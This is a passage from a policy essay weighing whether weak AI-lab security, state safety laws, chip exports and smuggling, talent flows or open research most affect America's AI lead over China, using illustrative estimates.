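- Defence researchers would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove mathematically that programs do what they should.
- Intelligence agencies would warn labs about threats and speed up security clearances for key staff.

The programme is still a proposal. It is attractive because the government would pay for protection that no single lab has a good commercial reason to buy. Nevo proposes building the tools first and deciding later whether to use them, so most of the programme wouldn't slow research. Covino and Delaney, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, also argue that companies need the government's help, especially with models they haven't released.

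Deterring theft may be more urgent than building stronger defences. More than 20 specialists ranked possible measures for *AI Security Priorities* and put a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage first. Chips that protect data while it is in use came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Deterrence would require much less of the labs, because the government would threaten to punish states that steal from them. But it would work only if China expected the United States to detect a theft and trace it to Beijing.

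## Does weak security cost more of the American lead than safety regulation does?

Weak security probably reduces America's lead more than its current safety laws do, because those laws slow a leading lab by days at most. The comparison is much less clear for rules that would delay every new model by a month, and a long pause that only America observed would reduce the lead more than theft could. Nobody knows how likely a theft is, but it is possible to calculate how likely it would have to be to reduce the lead more than a given rule. A country can also have both safety laws and secure labs. The existing laws require labs to describe how they protect their weights, but not to protect them well enough to stop a foreign state from stealing them.

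### What the laws cost

Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten that safety laws add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and assumed that OpenAI would spend $25 million on the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add a tenth of a per cent. People at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from staff, complexity and delay, and suggested 1 per cent in all. He added another 1 per cent for what safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits. At 2 per cent, a lab that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times bigger.

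The estimate depends on the training run being very expensive. If a run costs $500 million, which is closer to other published figures, $25 million is 5 per cent of the cost. But a law costs a lab only the money that the lab wouldn't otherwise have spent, and the legislatures of California and New York both wrote into their laws that the major developers had already adopted safety policies voluntarily.

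Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that direct cost is the wrong thing to measure. He argues that a lab can't keep compliance separate from the rest of its work because the extra coordination slows everyone down. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees (2.5 per cent) work in the legal department, but he thinks the strain on the business is far greater than that share. He also doubts that the young researchers labs want to hire would put up with more paperwork.

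Krishnan is probably right that delay is a bigger burden than the tests themselves, and the people Alexander asked said something similar. But Krishnan doesn't estimate the delay. Facebook's lawyers presumably handle advertising, privacy and lawsuits worldwide, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a law that requires a few documents a year. The effect on hiring may be small too. One of Krishnan's readers, who knows many AI researchers, replied that they generally want to build advanced AI with some care and that many had ended up at Anthropic.

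Some of the laws that worry Krishnan deal not with safety but with issues such as deepfakes or discrimination by algorithms. Alexander agrees that some of these could do harm. Colorado's AI Act would require schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions to assess it for discrimination every year and let people appeal. That would slow the adoption of AI, and Alexander thinks adoption is where China hopes to win. The Act would have little effect on the training of frontier models, so the calculations below leave out such laws.

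As written, the state laws would delay releases very little. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a lab must publish a report on each new frontier model before or at the same time as it releases the model. It needs no one's permission, and the document that labs already publish with a new model can serve as the report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "very light-touch". New York comes closest to making labs wait, because under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer can't offer a frontier model in the state until it has filed a form about its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

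Abiri goes further, arguing that good regulation often speeds up innovation because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Much of the research he cites is about environmental rules, and one review he relies on found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small, which is some reassurance that regulation would not do very large harm. But a carmaker can usually survive a rival being a month ahead, and the China objection is about whether America can. It is safer to assume that regulation slows innovation rather than speeding it up.

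### From money to days

Alexander's rule of thumb is that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. This fits the growth rates already given. Training compute that grows fourfold a year takes 20 months to grow tenfold, and effective compute that grows 13-fold a year takes 11 months. If *T* is the time that a tenfold advantage is worth and *r* is the extra cost of training, a lab with a fixed budget falls behind by:

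*T* × log₁₀(1 + *r*)

| Extra cost of training | If tenfold compute is worth one year | If it is worth two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 3 days |
| 2% | 3 days | 6 days |
| 5% | 8 days | 15 days |
| 10% | 15 days | 30 days |

Alexander acknowledges that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, so the table goes up to 10 per cent. A lab that can raise more money may lose less time than the table shows, because it can pay the extra cost without buying fewer chips.

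An extra cost leaves the lab a fixed number of days behind. The friction Krishnan describes would be worse, because the delay would accumulate. If rules slowed research by 2.5 per cent, the lab would lose nine days every year. At 10 per cent, it would lose more than a month every year.

Tight security causes the same kind of friction as the state laws, and probably more of it. The strictest protection for research secrets would stop researchers from sharing ideas or working at home, which the state laws don't do. Anyone who finds Krishnan's argument convincing should worry at least as much about the friction from hardening a lab.

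### How likely would a theft have to be?

The expected loss from theft is the chance of a theft, *p*, multiplied by the share of the lead it would remove, *s*, and by the lead itself, *L*. If a safety rule makes American models late by *D*, theft and the rule cost the same when:

*p* = *D* / (*s* × *L*)

Suppose the lead is seven months, or about 213 days, and a theft would remove all of it. The expected loss from theft is then greater than the loss from a six-day delay if theft is more than 3 per cent likely. The break-even probability is 14 per cent for a one-month delay and 43 per cent for a three-month delay. These inputs are illustrative, so the next table varies them.

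| Lead | Share a theft would remove | Six-day delay | One-month delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | All | 5% | 25% | 75% |
| 4 months | Half | 10% | 50% | Never |
| 7 months | All | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| 7 months | Half | 6% | 29% | 86% |
| 9 months | All | 2% | 11% | 33% |
| 9 months | Half | 4% | 22% | 67% |

"Never" means that even a certain theft would cost less than the rule.

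This method favors the security reply because it measures the loss from a theft at its worst moment. A stolen model loses value as America builds better ones, whereas a rule that delays every model by a month shortens the lead for as long as it applies. With a seven-month lead, the total loss from one theft equals the loss from a one-month cut in the lead that lasts about two years. Theft therefore reduces the lead more than a one-month delay does only if it happens more than about once every two years. The break-even rate is about once in ten years for a six-day delay, and three times in two years for a three-month delay.

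Which method is better depends on why the lead matters. If it matters most at one critical moment, such as the day a lab automates AI research, the first method is more accurate, provided the theft happens around then. If America benefits steadily from being ahead, in business or defence, the second is better.

There is very little evidence on how likely a theft is. In the poll at the AI 2027 workshops, most participants expected a state to steal an American frontier model's weights before 2030. A 50 per cent chance spread evenly over five years is about 13 per cent a year. By the first method, a 13 per cent chance of losing a seven-month lead is an expected loss of 28 days, nearly five times the highest figure for a 2 per cent cost and about the same as a one-month delay. By the second method, the loss is still greater than that from a six-day delay but much smaller than that from a one-month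 delay.

Krishnan is much less worried than the people at those workshops. He writes that Chinese innovation doesn't seem to come from espionage or stolen weights, and that labs already spend a good deal to protect files worth billions of dollars. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft that would prove him wrong. But he is describing China's progress so far, and the calculation depends on how likely a theft is from now on.

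That chance may be rising. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission in April that China had little motive to steal AI until recently, when frontier models became useful to hackers. Anthropic had not put Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, on public sale, so China could learn its capabilities only by stealing it. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of newly discovered flaws, which would attract any intelligence service. Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, also sees some reasons for China to hold back. Its companies mostly compete by spreading cheap models that are good enough, and its government is wary of depending on foreign technology.

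### The part that hardening would save

Neither method should count the whole risk of theft as a cost of weak security. Some of the risk would remain however hard a lab tried, and reducing the rest would slow the lab down. If hardening lowers the chance of theft from *p*₀ to *p*₁ and delays the lab by *H*, it saves:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *s* × *L* − *H*

Suppose, again only for illustration, that the chance of a theft this year is 40 per cent with weak security and 10 per cent after hardening, and that a theft would remove the whole seven-month lead. The expected loss under weak security is 2.8 months, and hardening would prevent 2.1 months of it. If hardening also slowed research by 10 per cent for the year, that would take 1.2 months off the lead, leaving a net gain of 0.9 months. This gain is more than four times as long as a six-day delay, but slightly shorter than a one-month delay.

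If the risk of theft is lower to begin with, hardening on this scale may not be worthwhile. Cutting the chance of theft from 13 to 3 per cent would save 0.7 months of the American lead but lose 1.2 months. Measures that cause little delay, such as deleting spare copies of the weights, could still be worthwhile.

Weak security also reduces the expected effect of regulation on the lead, because a delay cannot shorten a lead that theft has already wiped out. If there is a 40 per cent chance that theft will wipe out the lead, a one-month delay shortens it by 0.6 months on average instead of one. People who oppose safety laws because of China therefore have a strong reason to want secure labs, since theft may otherwise erase the lead they are trying to protect.

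### Do safety laws make labs more secure?

A safety law that improved security could save as much of the American lead as it loses. If the lead is seven months and a theft would remove all of it, a law that shortens the lead by six days must lower the chance of a theft by about 3 percentage points to break even, and one that shortens it by a month must lower that chance by about 14 points.

California, New York and Illinois have passed similarly structured laws on frontier AI. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) addresses similar issues. CSET explains that the code is voluntary and that companies can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act.

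| Law or code | Status | What a lab must do to protect its weights | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Publish how it secures unreleased weights, then do what it has published | None required |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same, but "in detail" | None required |
| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in the other two states | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
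| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025, voluntary | Name the attackers it wants to stop, and take suitable measures | Independent security reviews |

None of these would stop a capable foreign government. The state laws' main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. California and New York don't set a minimum level of security, so a lab at SL2 could comply. Their security requirements cover model weights but not research secrets. Labs may also redact details that would endanger their security, which is sensible but leaves outsiders with little information for judging it.

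The Illinois audit is an improvement. California and New York have nothing like it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and Akerman notes that neither state yet has a clear way to check whether a lab follows its own policy. But the Illinois auditors will check only whether a lab has kept its promises, so a lab that promises little will find it easy to pass.

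Enforcing a lab's own promises could even encourage it to promise less. In New York, a large lab that breaks its published safety policy will risk a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are far too small to make a leading lab pay for serious hardening, but they might be enough for its lawyers to advise against publishing a security target it could miss.

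California requires labs to report serious incidents within 15 days, and New York within 72 hours, but both count the theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315 Engrossed*, an earlier text of the Illinois law, has the same condition. If Chinese spies copied America's best model and nobody was hurt, the lab would apparently not have to tell any of the three states.

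New York's original definition was broader. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, it covered compromised weights if the event gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A theft by a hostile state might well have qualified. The legislature later replaced that definition with California's narrower one.

Requiring labs to report every known theft of weights, confidentially if necessary, would place almost no burden on them. Governments would learn about thefts that labs might otherwise keep quiet. A lack of reports would also become better evidence that no theft had happened, although labs can't report thefts they fail to notice.

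The EU code is more demanding. According to ALLAI (2025), the measures a lab must take depend on the "Security Goal" it sets, but they include protection against insiders and unauthorised network access. ASIS International lists background checks, training on insider threats and independent security reviews. Some of these match parts of RAND's SL2 and SL3. But if European regulators accepted a lab's goal of stopping only criminals and insiders, the lab could meet that goal and still be vulnerable to state attackers.

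The laws might do more for security by giving employees a way to complain. California and New York forbid large labs from making misleading statements about how they follow their safety policies, and California protects some employees who report problems. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company had ignored reports of security flaws. A lab that did this now would risk someone taking the complaint to the state. Nobody has shown that this reduces the chance of a theft, let alone by 3 percentage points.

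### A federal standard

Lohn thinks the security requirements in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are too generic, and wants mandatory federal standards that are more specific. He would apply them only to large companies, and thinks any company above California's thresholds could afford the extra spending. A federal rule would also remove the competitive disadvantage a company faces when it strengthens its security and its competitors don't.

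If Congress won't pass such a law, Lohn suggests following the example of pipelines and railways. The Transportation Security Administration issued mandatory cybersecurity directives for both, and kept them under Biden and Trump. Lohn thinks the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may be able to do the same for AI companies, or at least make them report breaches. But CISA has lost staff to layoffs, so it might have trouble enforcing demanding rules.

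Lohn's last suggestion doesn't need a regulator. He says Congress should demand assurances that AI companies can protect their technology before it grants their requests for energy, financing and relief from various rules. This condition would reach the labs with the most ambitious building plans, which probably also have the technology most worth stealing.

A federal standard set at about SL4 would be the first American safety rule aimed at state attackers. It would also slow the labs far more than the existing laws do. If it slowed them by 1.2 months in its first year, it would have to lower that year's chance of losing a seven-month lead by about 17 percentage points to offset the delay. A standard would be much easier to justify if it began with the measures that slow research least, such as rules on spare copies, limits on outgoing data, and breach reporting.

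### When the reply defeats the China objection

The objection that safety regulation helps China fails against laws like SB 53, and would fail even if the labs were perfectly secure. A delay of a few days hardly matters when the lead is six to nine months. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws also cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which would include the larger Chinese companies. The rules themselves therefore don't favour China, although Illinois would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou.

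The objection is more serious when it concerns what today's laws might become. Krishnan warns that rules tend to expand, and gives aviation security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. Alexander uses the same example to argue for light rules now, on the grounds that governments overreact after a disaster. Suppose there were a 10 per cent chance of an AI disaster that led Washington to freeze development for a year. If light rules halved that chance, they would save 18 days on average, three times the highest figure for a 2 per cent cost. Whether they would halve it is unknown.

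The security reply matters most in debates over heavier rules, such as compulsory tests that delay every model by a month. That is a seventh of the lead, so opponents are right to call it a real loss. The reply is strong if theft is fairly likely, better security would remove much of the risk, and opponents still refuse to require it. It is strongest against anyone who shares Marc Andreessen's assumption that China downloads the labs' research every night, because if he is right, there is little secret research left for a month's delay to put at risk.

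The reply still doesn't work against someone who wants strict security and no other rules. To persuade them, a defender of a rule that shortens the lead by a month would have to show that the rule improves security enough to make up for that month, or that its other benefits, such as preventing a disaster, justify the loss.

Weak security also can't justify a long pause by America alone. A single theft can at worst leave the two countries level. If America stopped for a year with a seven-month lead and China kept up its pace, China would finish the year five months ahead. Even a six-month pause would shrink the lead by as much, on average, as an 86 per cent chance of losing all of it to theft. Chinese labs that depend on copying American models would probably slow down too, but nobody knows by how much.

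Few people are asking for such a pause. Alexander points out that even Pause AI, the most extreme organisation he discusses, mainly wants an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. Lab security would matter more during either kind of pause than it does now, because America wouldn't be building better models and a stolen one would keep its full value until the pause ended.

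## Do chips, talent and open research help China more than weak lab security?

American chips probably help China more than weak lab security does now. Without the chips they smuggle in or rent abroad, Chinese companies might be another four to nine months behind. Theft from labs could help nearly as much, but only if China has spies who supply a steady flow of new methods, and nobody has shown publicly that it does. The effects of talent and open research are harder to assess because America also gains so much from both. Theft will matter more if labs stop selling their best models.

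### One yardstick

The main channel is the one whose closure would add the most months to the American lead once the change had taken effect, with the other channels left open. A channel that is already nearly closed will score low on this measure, even if reopening it would greatly reduce the lead.

Scott Alexander's rule that ten times more compute is worth 12 to 24 months gives a rough way to convert chips into lead time. If closing a channel would divide China's compute by *k*, the lead over China would grow by 12 to 24 months multiplied by log₁₀(*k*). Halving China's compute would therefore add about four to seven months.

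The rule may overstate how much chips help. America has about ten times as much compute as China, which by this rule should give it a lead of one to two years, but its actual lead is six to nine months. Copying, theft, published research and good Chinese engineers could all explain the difference. America also divides its chips among more companies and uses them to serve far more customers, which could also be a reason.

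### What chip sales would do

The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) considered whether Nvidia should be allowed to sell China the B30A, which would have half the performance of the B300, Nvidia's best chip at the time, at about half the price. It projected how much compute each country would add in 2026, with American companies producing the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies about 167,000. The last column of the table applies Alexander's rule and assumes that each ratio lasts until the new chips outnumber the old ones.

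| Policy | American advantage in added compute | Lead compared with smuggling alone |
|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 31x | 5–10 months longer |
| No sales, smuggling continues | 11.7x | The same |
| Nvidia sells China the share it bought before the 2022 controls | 4.0x | 6–11 months shorter |
| Chinese buyers stockpile B30As | 2.4x | 8–17 months shorter |
| All American chip companies sell to China | 1.6x | 10–21 months shorter |

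In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander rounds the main results to 31-fold without smuggling, tenfold with it and about twofold with free sales. Smuggling makes a large difference because China produces so few chips. The projection assumes that smugglers get 4 per cent of American output, or 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than all Chinese chipmakers together would produce.

The table also assumes that factories could make extra chips for China. If every chip sold there meant one fewer for other customers, the last policy would leave China adding slightly more compute than America.

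Supporters of selling AI chips to China usually argue that sales take customers away from Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, and so slow Chinese chipmaking. The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so imports would add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

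Alexander notes that some of the most vocal opponents of safety laws, including David Sacks, have also worked to loosen export controls. Anyone who holds both positions because of China has misjudged which policy matters more, since the safety laws delay US labs by days, while unrestricted chip sales could set the US back by more than its entire current lead.

### What happened in 2026

President Trump refused to allow sales of the B30A, but in December 2025 he approved sales of the older H200. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that unlimited H200 sales would cut the American advantage in added compute to between 1.2-fold and 6.7-fold. But the rule that followed in January limited shipments to half the quantity that went to American customers and required officials to review each application, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped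 US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

Much of the limit on supply then came from Beijing, which restricted H200 imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Some had got through, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of products from the H200's generation in the quarter to late October. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

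Closing the legal channel further would therefore add little to the American lead, but reopening it could still reduce that lead. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, the chip researchers use as a common unit of computing power. If Beijing let in the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the lead might shrink by one to three months.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. To reach its estimate, Epoch AI added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing and allowed for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China and how many each one sold, which gave about 700,000.

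The public cases involve nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, almost 90 per cent of them in two cases. In one, prosecutors accuse people connected with the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that appears to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. No court has yet ruled on most of these allegations.

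Other evidence also suggests that China is obtaining access to restricted AI chips. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns typical of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models. Those patterns wouldn't show whether the developers had smuggled the chips or rented them.

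Chinese companies long found it easier to rent advanced chips than to buy them. An American rule of October 2023 barred sales of these chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, but didn't clearly stop them from renting time on the chips. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries grew to meet the demand, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on American leadership in AI, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way.

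ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including rented chips. A ChinaTalk colleague who hadn't seen that figure got almost the same one by estimating demand for compute instead of counting chips. Epoch AI's numbers imply that China has about 1.9 million H100-equivalents within its borders, of which 1.2 million are legal imports or Chinese products. Subtracting Epoch's figure from ChinaTalk's suggests that China rents about 0.9 million, but this is a crude estimate because the two sources use different methods.

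On these figures, ending both smuggling and renting would cut Chinese compute from 2.8 million to 1.2 million, a factor of 2.3, and add four to nine months to the American lead. Ending only smuggling would add one to three months, and ending only renting would add two to four.

The Commerce Department moved to restrict chip rentals on 16 November 2026. Its new rule requires suppliers to get a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

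The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The department had told companies that export rules didn't cover selling computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill in Congress that would have given it this authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Enforcing the rules against chip smuggling looks much cheaper than building the most secure data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. Alexander says the office responsible for export controls has about $50 million a year for its work on chips.

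### Talent

Closing the talent channel could widen or narrow America's lead, depending on how it was done. The lead would grow if fewer researchers left American labs for Chinese companies, but it would probably shrink if America kept Chinese researchers out, because so many of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China.

Lohn says Beijing has used rewards and pressure to bring researchers to China. The rewards include the Thousand Talents Program, which pays scientists to move there. He also thinks American policies that drove foreigners away have helped China recruit. But America has a good record of keeping the people it attracts. Lohn wants it to admit more foreign students and make researchers feel welcome.

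A researcher who moves to China brings knowledge that documents often leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to fix a training run that goes wrong. Lohn gives an example from chipmaking, where even a country with stolen designs would struggle to keep the most advanced lithography machines running, because that takes decades of experience held in engineers' heads.

This difference between hiring people and stealing files may be shrinking. Companies are writing down how their staff work so that AI agents can do the same jobs. Lohn expects this to let hackers reach more of the companies' know-how, so China might one day be able to steal some of what it can now get only by hiring engineers.

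A returning researcher is worth at most about as much as a spy with the same knowledge. If returnees doubled the efficiency of Chinese training, China would gain four to seven months by Alexander's rule. One person is unlikely to do that, because each researcher knows only part of a lab's work and that knowledge goes out of date.

### Open research and Chinese ideas

Open publication may have helped China more than any other channel in the past, since the transformer and other major advances appeared in public papers. Nobody can take those papers back, so the yardstick counts only what American organisations publish from now on. The leading labs already keep their best training methods secret.

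American labs still publish some work, especially on safety. Anthropic, for instance, has reported that someone can plant a hidden trigger in a model by adding 250 documents to its training data. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code behind its Olmo models. All this helps Chinese developers somewhat, but they have strong open models of their own. Lohn says China now leads in open models, and that even large American companies use Chinese ones because they can run them on their own servers.

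Software fixes are a less obvious kind of open publication. When a company releases a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and break into computers whose owners haven't installed it. Lohn warns that if American AI finds flaws much faster than people install fixes, China could gain a large supply of hacking tools. Keeping the fixes secret would leave everyone exposed, so America can't sensibly close this channel either.

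Chinese labs also invent their own methods. In 2024 DeepSeek published group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. Similar methods had usually needed a second model to predict the scores, so this one saves compute. DeepSeek also published multi-head latent attention that year. It compresses the record a model keeps of the text it has already read, so the model needs less memory to answer. Both methods are useful to a company short of chips, and American developers can use them too.

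China would still have these ideas even if America closed every channel, but they haven't given it an overall advantage in efficiency. Alexander finds no good evidence that Chinese models get more from their compute than American ones. Anthropic argues that a shortage of chips also slows the search for better methods, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

### Does China want the best model?

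Lohn thinks American companies want to build the most capable AI whatever it costs, while China wants as many people as possible to use its models. A free model that is good enough for most jobs takes customers from American companies and reduces America's influence as a supplier, so China doesn't need to steal the world's best model to achieve its goal.

Beijing also distrusts foreign technology. It blocks American AI services and has been slow to accept American chips, even though Chinese companies are short of them. Lohn suggests that Chinese leaders fear being cut off in a crisis and know that a developer can build its own views or hidden triggers into a model. A stolen model could contain these too.

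Chinese labs began giving models away partly because they were behind. Jordan Schneider, the editor of ChinaTalk, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* that early Chinese models were so far behind that nobody would have tried them if they hadn't been free. Xi Jinping endorsed openness in a speech in July 2026. Schneider doubts that giving models away gives China much power over other countries, because those countries can easily switch from one free model to another.

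But Chinese companies have put a lot of effort into copying American models, so they clearly want more ability than they can produce alone. An intelligence service may also have different needs from a company selling cheap AI. A Chinese attacker has already used Anthropic's models against real targets without stealing the models. Attackers can't do that with a model that isn't on public sale, such as Mythos, so Lohn thinks the motive for theft is growing.

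In its own essay, Anthropic gives more weight to how capable the models are. It argues that Chinese labs have stayed close by evading chip controls and distilling American models, and that closing both routes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Today's lead is six to nine months, so the gain would be three to 18 months. Anthropic doesn't show how it reached the 12-to-24-month range, but it also cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times China's compute. Under Alexander's rule, that would amount to a lead of 12 to 25 months.

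The essay doesn't list stolen weights among the ways China stays close. This is mild evidence that Anthropic considers theft less important at present, but the company stands to benefit from this view. Chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its competitors with little burden on Anthropic, whereas a focus on theft would draw attention to its own security.

### How the channels affect one another

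A country needs chips to use stolen weights. Schneider points out that if a Chinese model were as good as an American one, Chinese intelligence would still have 10 to 100 times fewer chips to run it on for hacking. Export controls therefore limit what a thief can do with a stolen model. They may also weaken distillation, because a company needs compute to train on the answers it collects.

But by lengthening America's lead, export controls also increase what China gains from stealing a model, because the total gain from a theft grows with the square of the lead. If tighter controls raised the lead from seven to 12 months, China's gain from one theft would nearly triple, provided it still had enough chips to run the model. China would then have a stronger reason to attempt a theft, so America would need better lab security even more than it does now.

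Stolen methods multiply the effect of whatever compute a country has. Under Alexander's rule, doubling efficiency advances a country by the same number of months whether it has few chips or many.

Closing one channel also leads China to use the others more. The Financial Times reported that after America restricted the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in about three months. Earlier controls had pushed Chinese companies into renting chips. If America stopped smuggling, renting and distillation, theft would be one of the few ways left to catch up quickly. The estimates for each channel are probably too high because they assume that China wouldn't use the others more if that channel were closed.

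### The ranking today

The next table roughly ranks the channels. Its figures for model weights assume a seven-month lead and a 13 to 40 per cent chance of a theft each year.

| Channel | How much closing it would add to the lead | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled and rented chips | 4–9 months | How many chips China rents, and what compute is worth |
| Distillation | Something, but nobody has measured it | How much of Chinese progress depends on it |
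| Stolen methods | Nothing if China has no spies in place, 4–7 months if spies have doubled Chinese efficiency | Whether such spies exist |
| Researchers who move to China | Unknown, probably less than a well-placed spy network | What they know, and how quickly it goes out of date |
| Stolen weights | Less than 1 month on average, up to 7 months just after a theft | How likely a theft is |
| Licensed chip sales | Little, since sales have stopped | Whether they resume |
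| New open research | Probably little | What labs would otherwise publish |

Chips rank first because the flow is large and well documented. Distillation ranks second because it certainly happens, though nobody can quantify it. Stolen methods rank third, but that ranking depends on how much spies are taking, which outsiders can't see. If Chinese spies were supplying every new method from several labs, weak security could be worth about as much to China as all its smuggled and rented chips.

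Weak lab security is probably not China's main channel of advantage now, though it could become the main one. That is a much weaker claim than people usually make.

### If models automate research

Weak security could become the more important channel once models can do AI research by themselves. A lab with such a model might keep it for its own use, and Chinese companies would then have nothing to distil. Published papers and human researchers would matter less, because most new ideas would come from a model that outsiders couldn't use. Theft might be the only quick way for China to get such a model.

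Suppose, for illustration, that the model triples the speed of research and that China is seven months from building its own. In those seven months America would make 21 months of ordinary progress and China seven, so the gap would grow by 14 months. If China stole the model and had enough chips to go equally fast, the gap wouldn't grow. If a chip shortage meant it could only double its speed, the gap would grow by seven months. The theft would save China seven to 14 months of ordinary progress, at least about as much as smuggled and rented chips are worth today.

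How much China could do with the model would still depend on its chips. Even in 2024, OpenAI used most of its compute for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Institute for Progress thinks a larger lead could come to depend mainly on how much compute is available to run automated researchers.

In that future, theft and chips would matter about equally, and theft might matter more if the labs' secret models were far better than any on sale.
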